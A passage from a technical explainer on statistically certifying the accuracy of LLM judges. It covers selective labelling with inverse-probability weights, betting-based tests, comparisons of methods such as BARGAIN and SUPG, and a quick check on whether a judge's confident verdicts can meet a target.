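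Their second experiment is closer to an abstaining judge. A language model reads a film review and stops early once it is confident, and the certificate limits the accuracy lost on reviews where the model stopped early. With 300 human labels and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the exact version let the model stop earlier at most points than human labels alone did, while the betting version never let it stop early. With 4,000 labels, the exact version no longer had an advantage, and the betting version did better.

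Adding the predicted labels to the calibration set as if they were human labels breaks the guarantee. In the ImageNet experiment, this made the error rate look lower than it was. The same would happen with a helper that shares the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also give some accepted pairs a higher chance of being labelled than others. In Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, the developer picks a probability q for each pair before seeing its label, then requests the label with that probability. A labelled disagreement counts as 1/q, or 5 if q is 0.2, and a pair without a label counts as 0. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the disagreement rate.

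These weighted counts aren't binomial, so the method uses the same kind of betting test as for graded losses, but with the weighted loss. The stake can't exceed 1/(1/q_min − α), where q_min is the smallest labelling probability, or the gambler's wealth could become negative.

The method helps when disagreement rates vary a lot among accepted pairs and the developer can predict where they are high. Suppose people disagree with 1% of the verdicts in one half of the accepted pairs and 9% in the other. The best labelling probability is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate, which means labelling pairs in the second half three times as often. The variance per label then falls from 0.0475 to 0.04, which saves about 16% of the labels in large samples. If the developer mistakenly labels the first half three times as often, the variance almost doubles instead.

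Uneven labelling also has a drawback in small samples. If there are no disagreements, this test needs about 23 labels to pass with equal labelling probabilities and about 46 with the three-to-one ratio. The number rises because the pairs with the lowest labelling probability limit the stake for every pair.

Xu and colleagues reduce the variance further by subtracting a predicted loss, as in prediction-powered inference. They report that their labelling rules needed fewer labels than simple alternatives in simulations and on real data. Their search over thresholds assumes that the risk changes steadily with the threshold, which may not be true of the disagreement rate. The test doesn't need that assumption at a single fixed threshold.

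Labelling only above a confidence floor is a simpler version of the same idea, and it allows the exact bound. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* goes further with BARGAIN, which runs a fixed sequence of tests and samples records for each threshold only when the sequence reaches it, so it uses no labels on thresholds far below the point where testing stops. BARGAIN reduced the use of an expensive model by up to 86% more than SUPG, an earlier method. But that figure includes every record the expensive model processed, not just the labels used for calibration, and the labels came from the model rather than from people.

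The bound matters as much as the sampling. SUPG labels high-scoring records more often but relies on a normal approximation, and in some cases it missed its target more than 75% of the time when δ was 10%. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) finds similar shortcuts in newer systems. LOTUS also combines weighted sampling with a normal approximation, and the basic version of Task Cascade uses the observed accuracy with no margin.

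### When none of this helps

Predicted labels and selective labelling make the estimate of R(λ) more precise, but they don't change R(λ). If the true disagreement rate is above α at every threshold, a more precise estimate only makes it clearer that the judge fails.

A new score can help such a judge if the old score was hiding a group of reliable verdicts, but sometimes that group is very small or doesn't exist. On Arena100K, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the simpler rules in Zhu and colleagues' study had a squared error of 0.232 with the largest label budget, compared with 0.25 for always predicting a 50% chance for each answer. If the predicted probabilities were well calibrated, an error of 0.232 would mean that at most 11% of pairs could be accepted with 90% agreement. The prospects are worse for Llama-8B on JudgeBench, where the judge was right on 55% of comparisons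 and Radharapu and colleagues' probe ranked a correct verdict above an incorrect one only 52% of the time.

A developer can check for this problem before paying for a full calibration set by labelling 50 pairs drawn at random from the judge's most confident verdicts. If people disagree with the judge on 10 of them, the judge is unlikely to meet a 90% target on such verdicts, because a true disagreement rate of 10% would produce 10 or more disagreements only 2.5% of the time. The developer then needs a better judge or a lower target, and new labels to certify either one.
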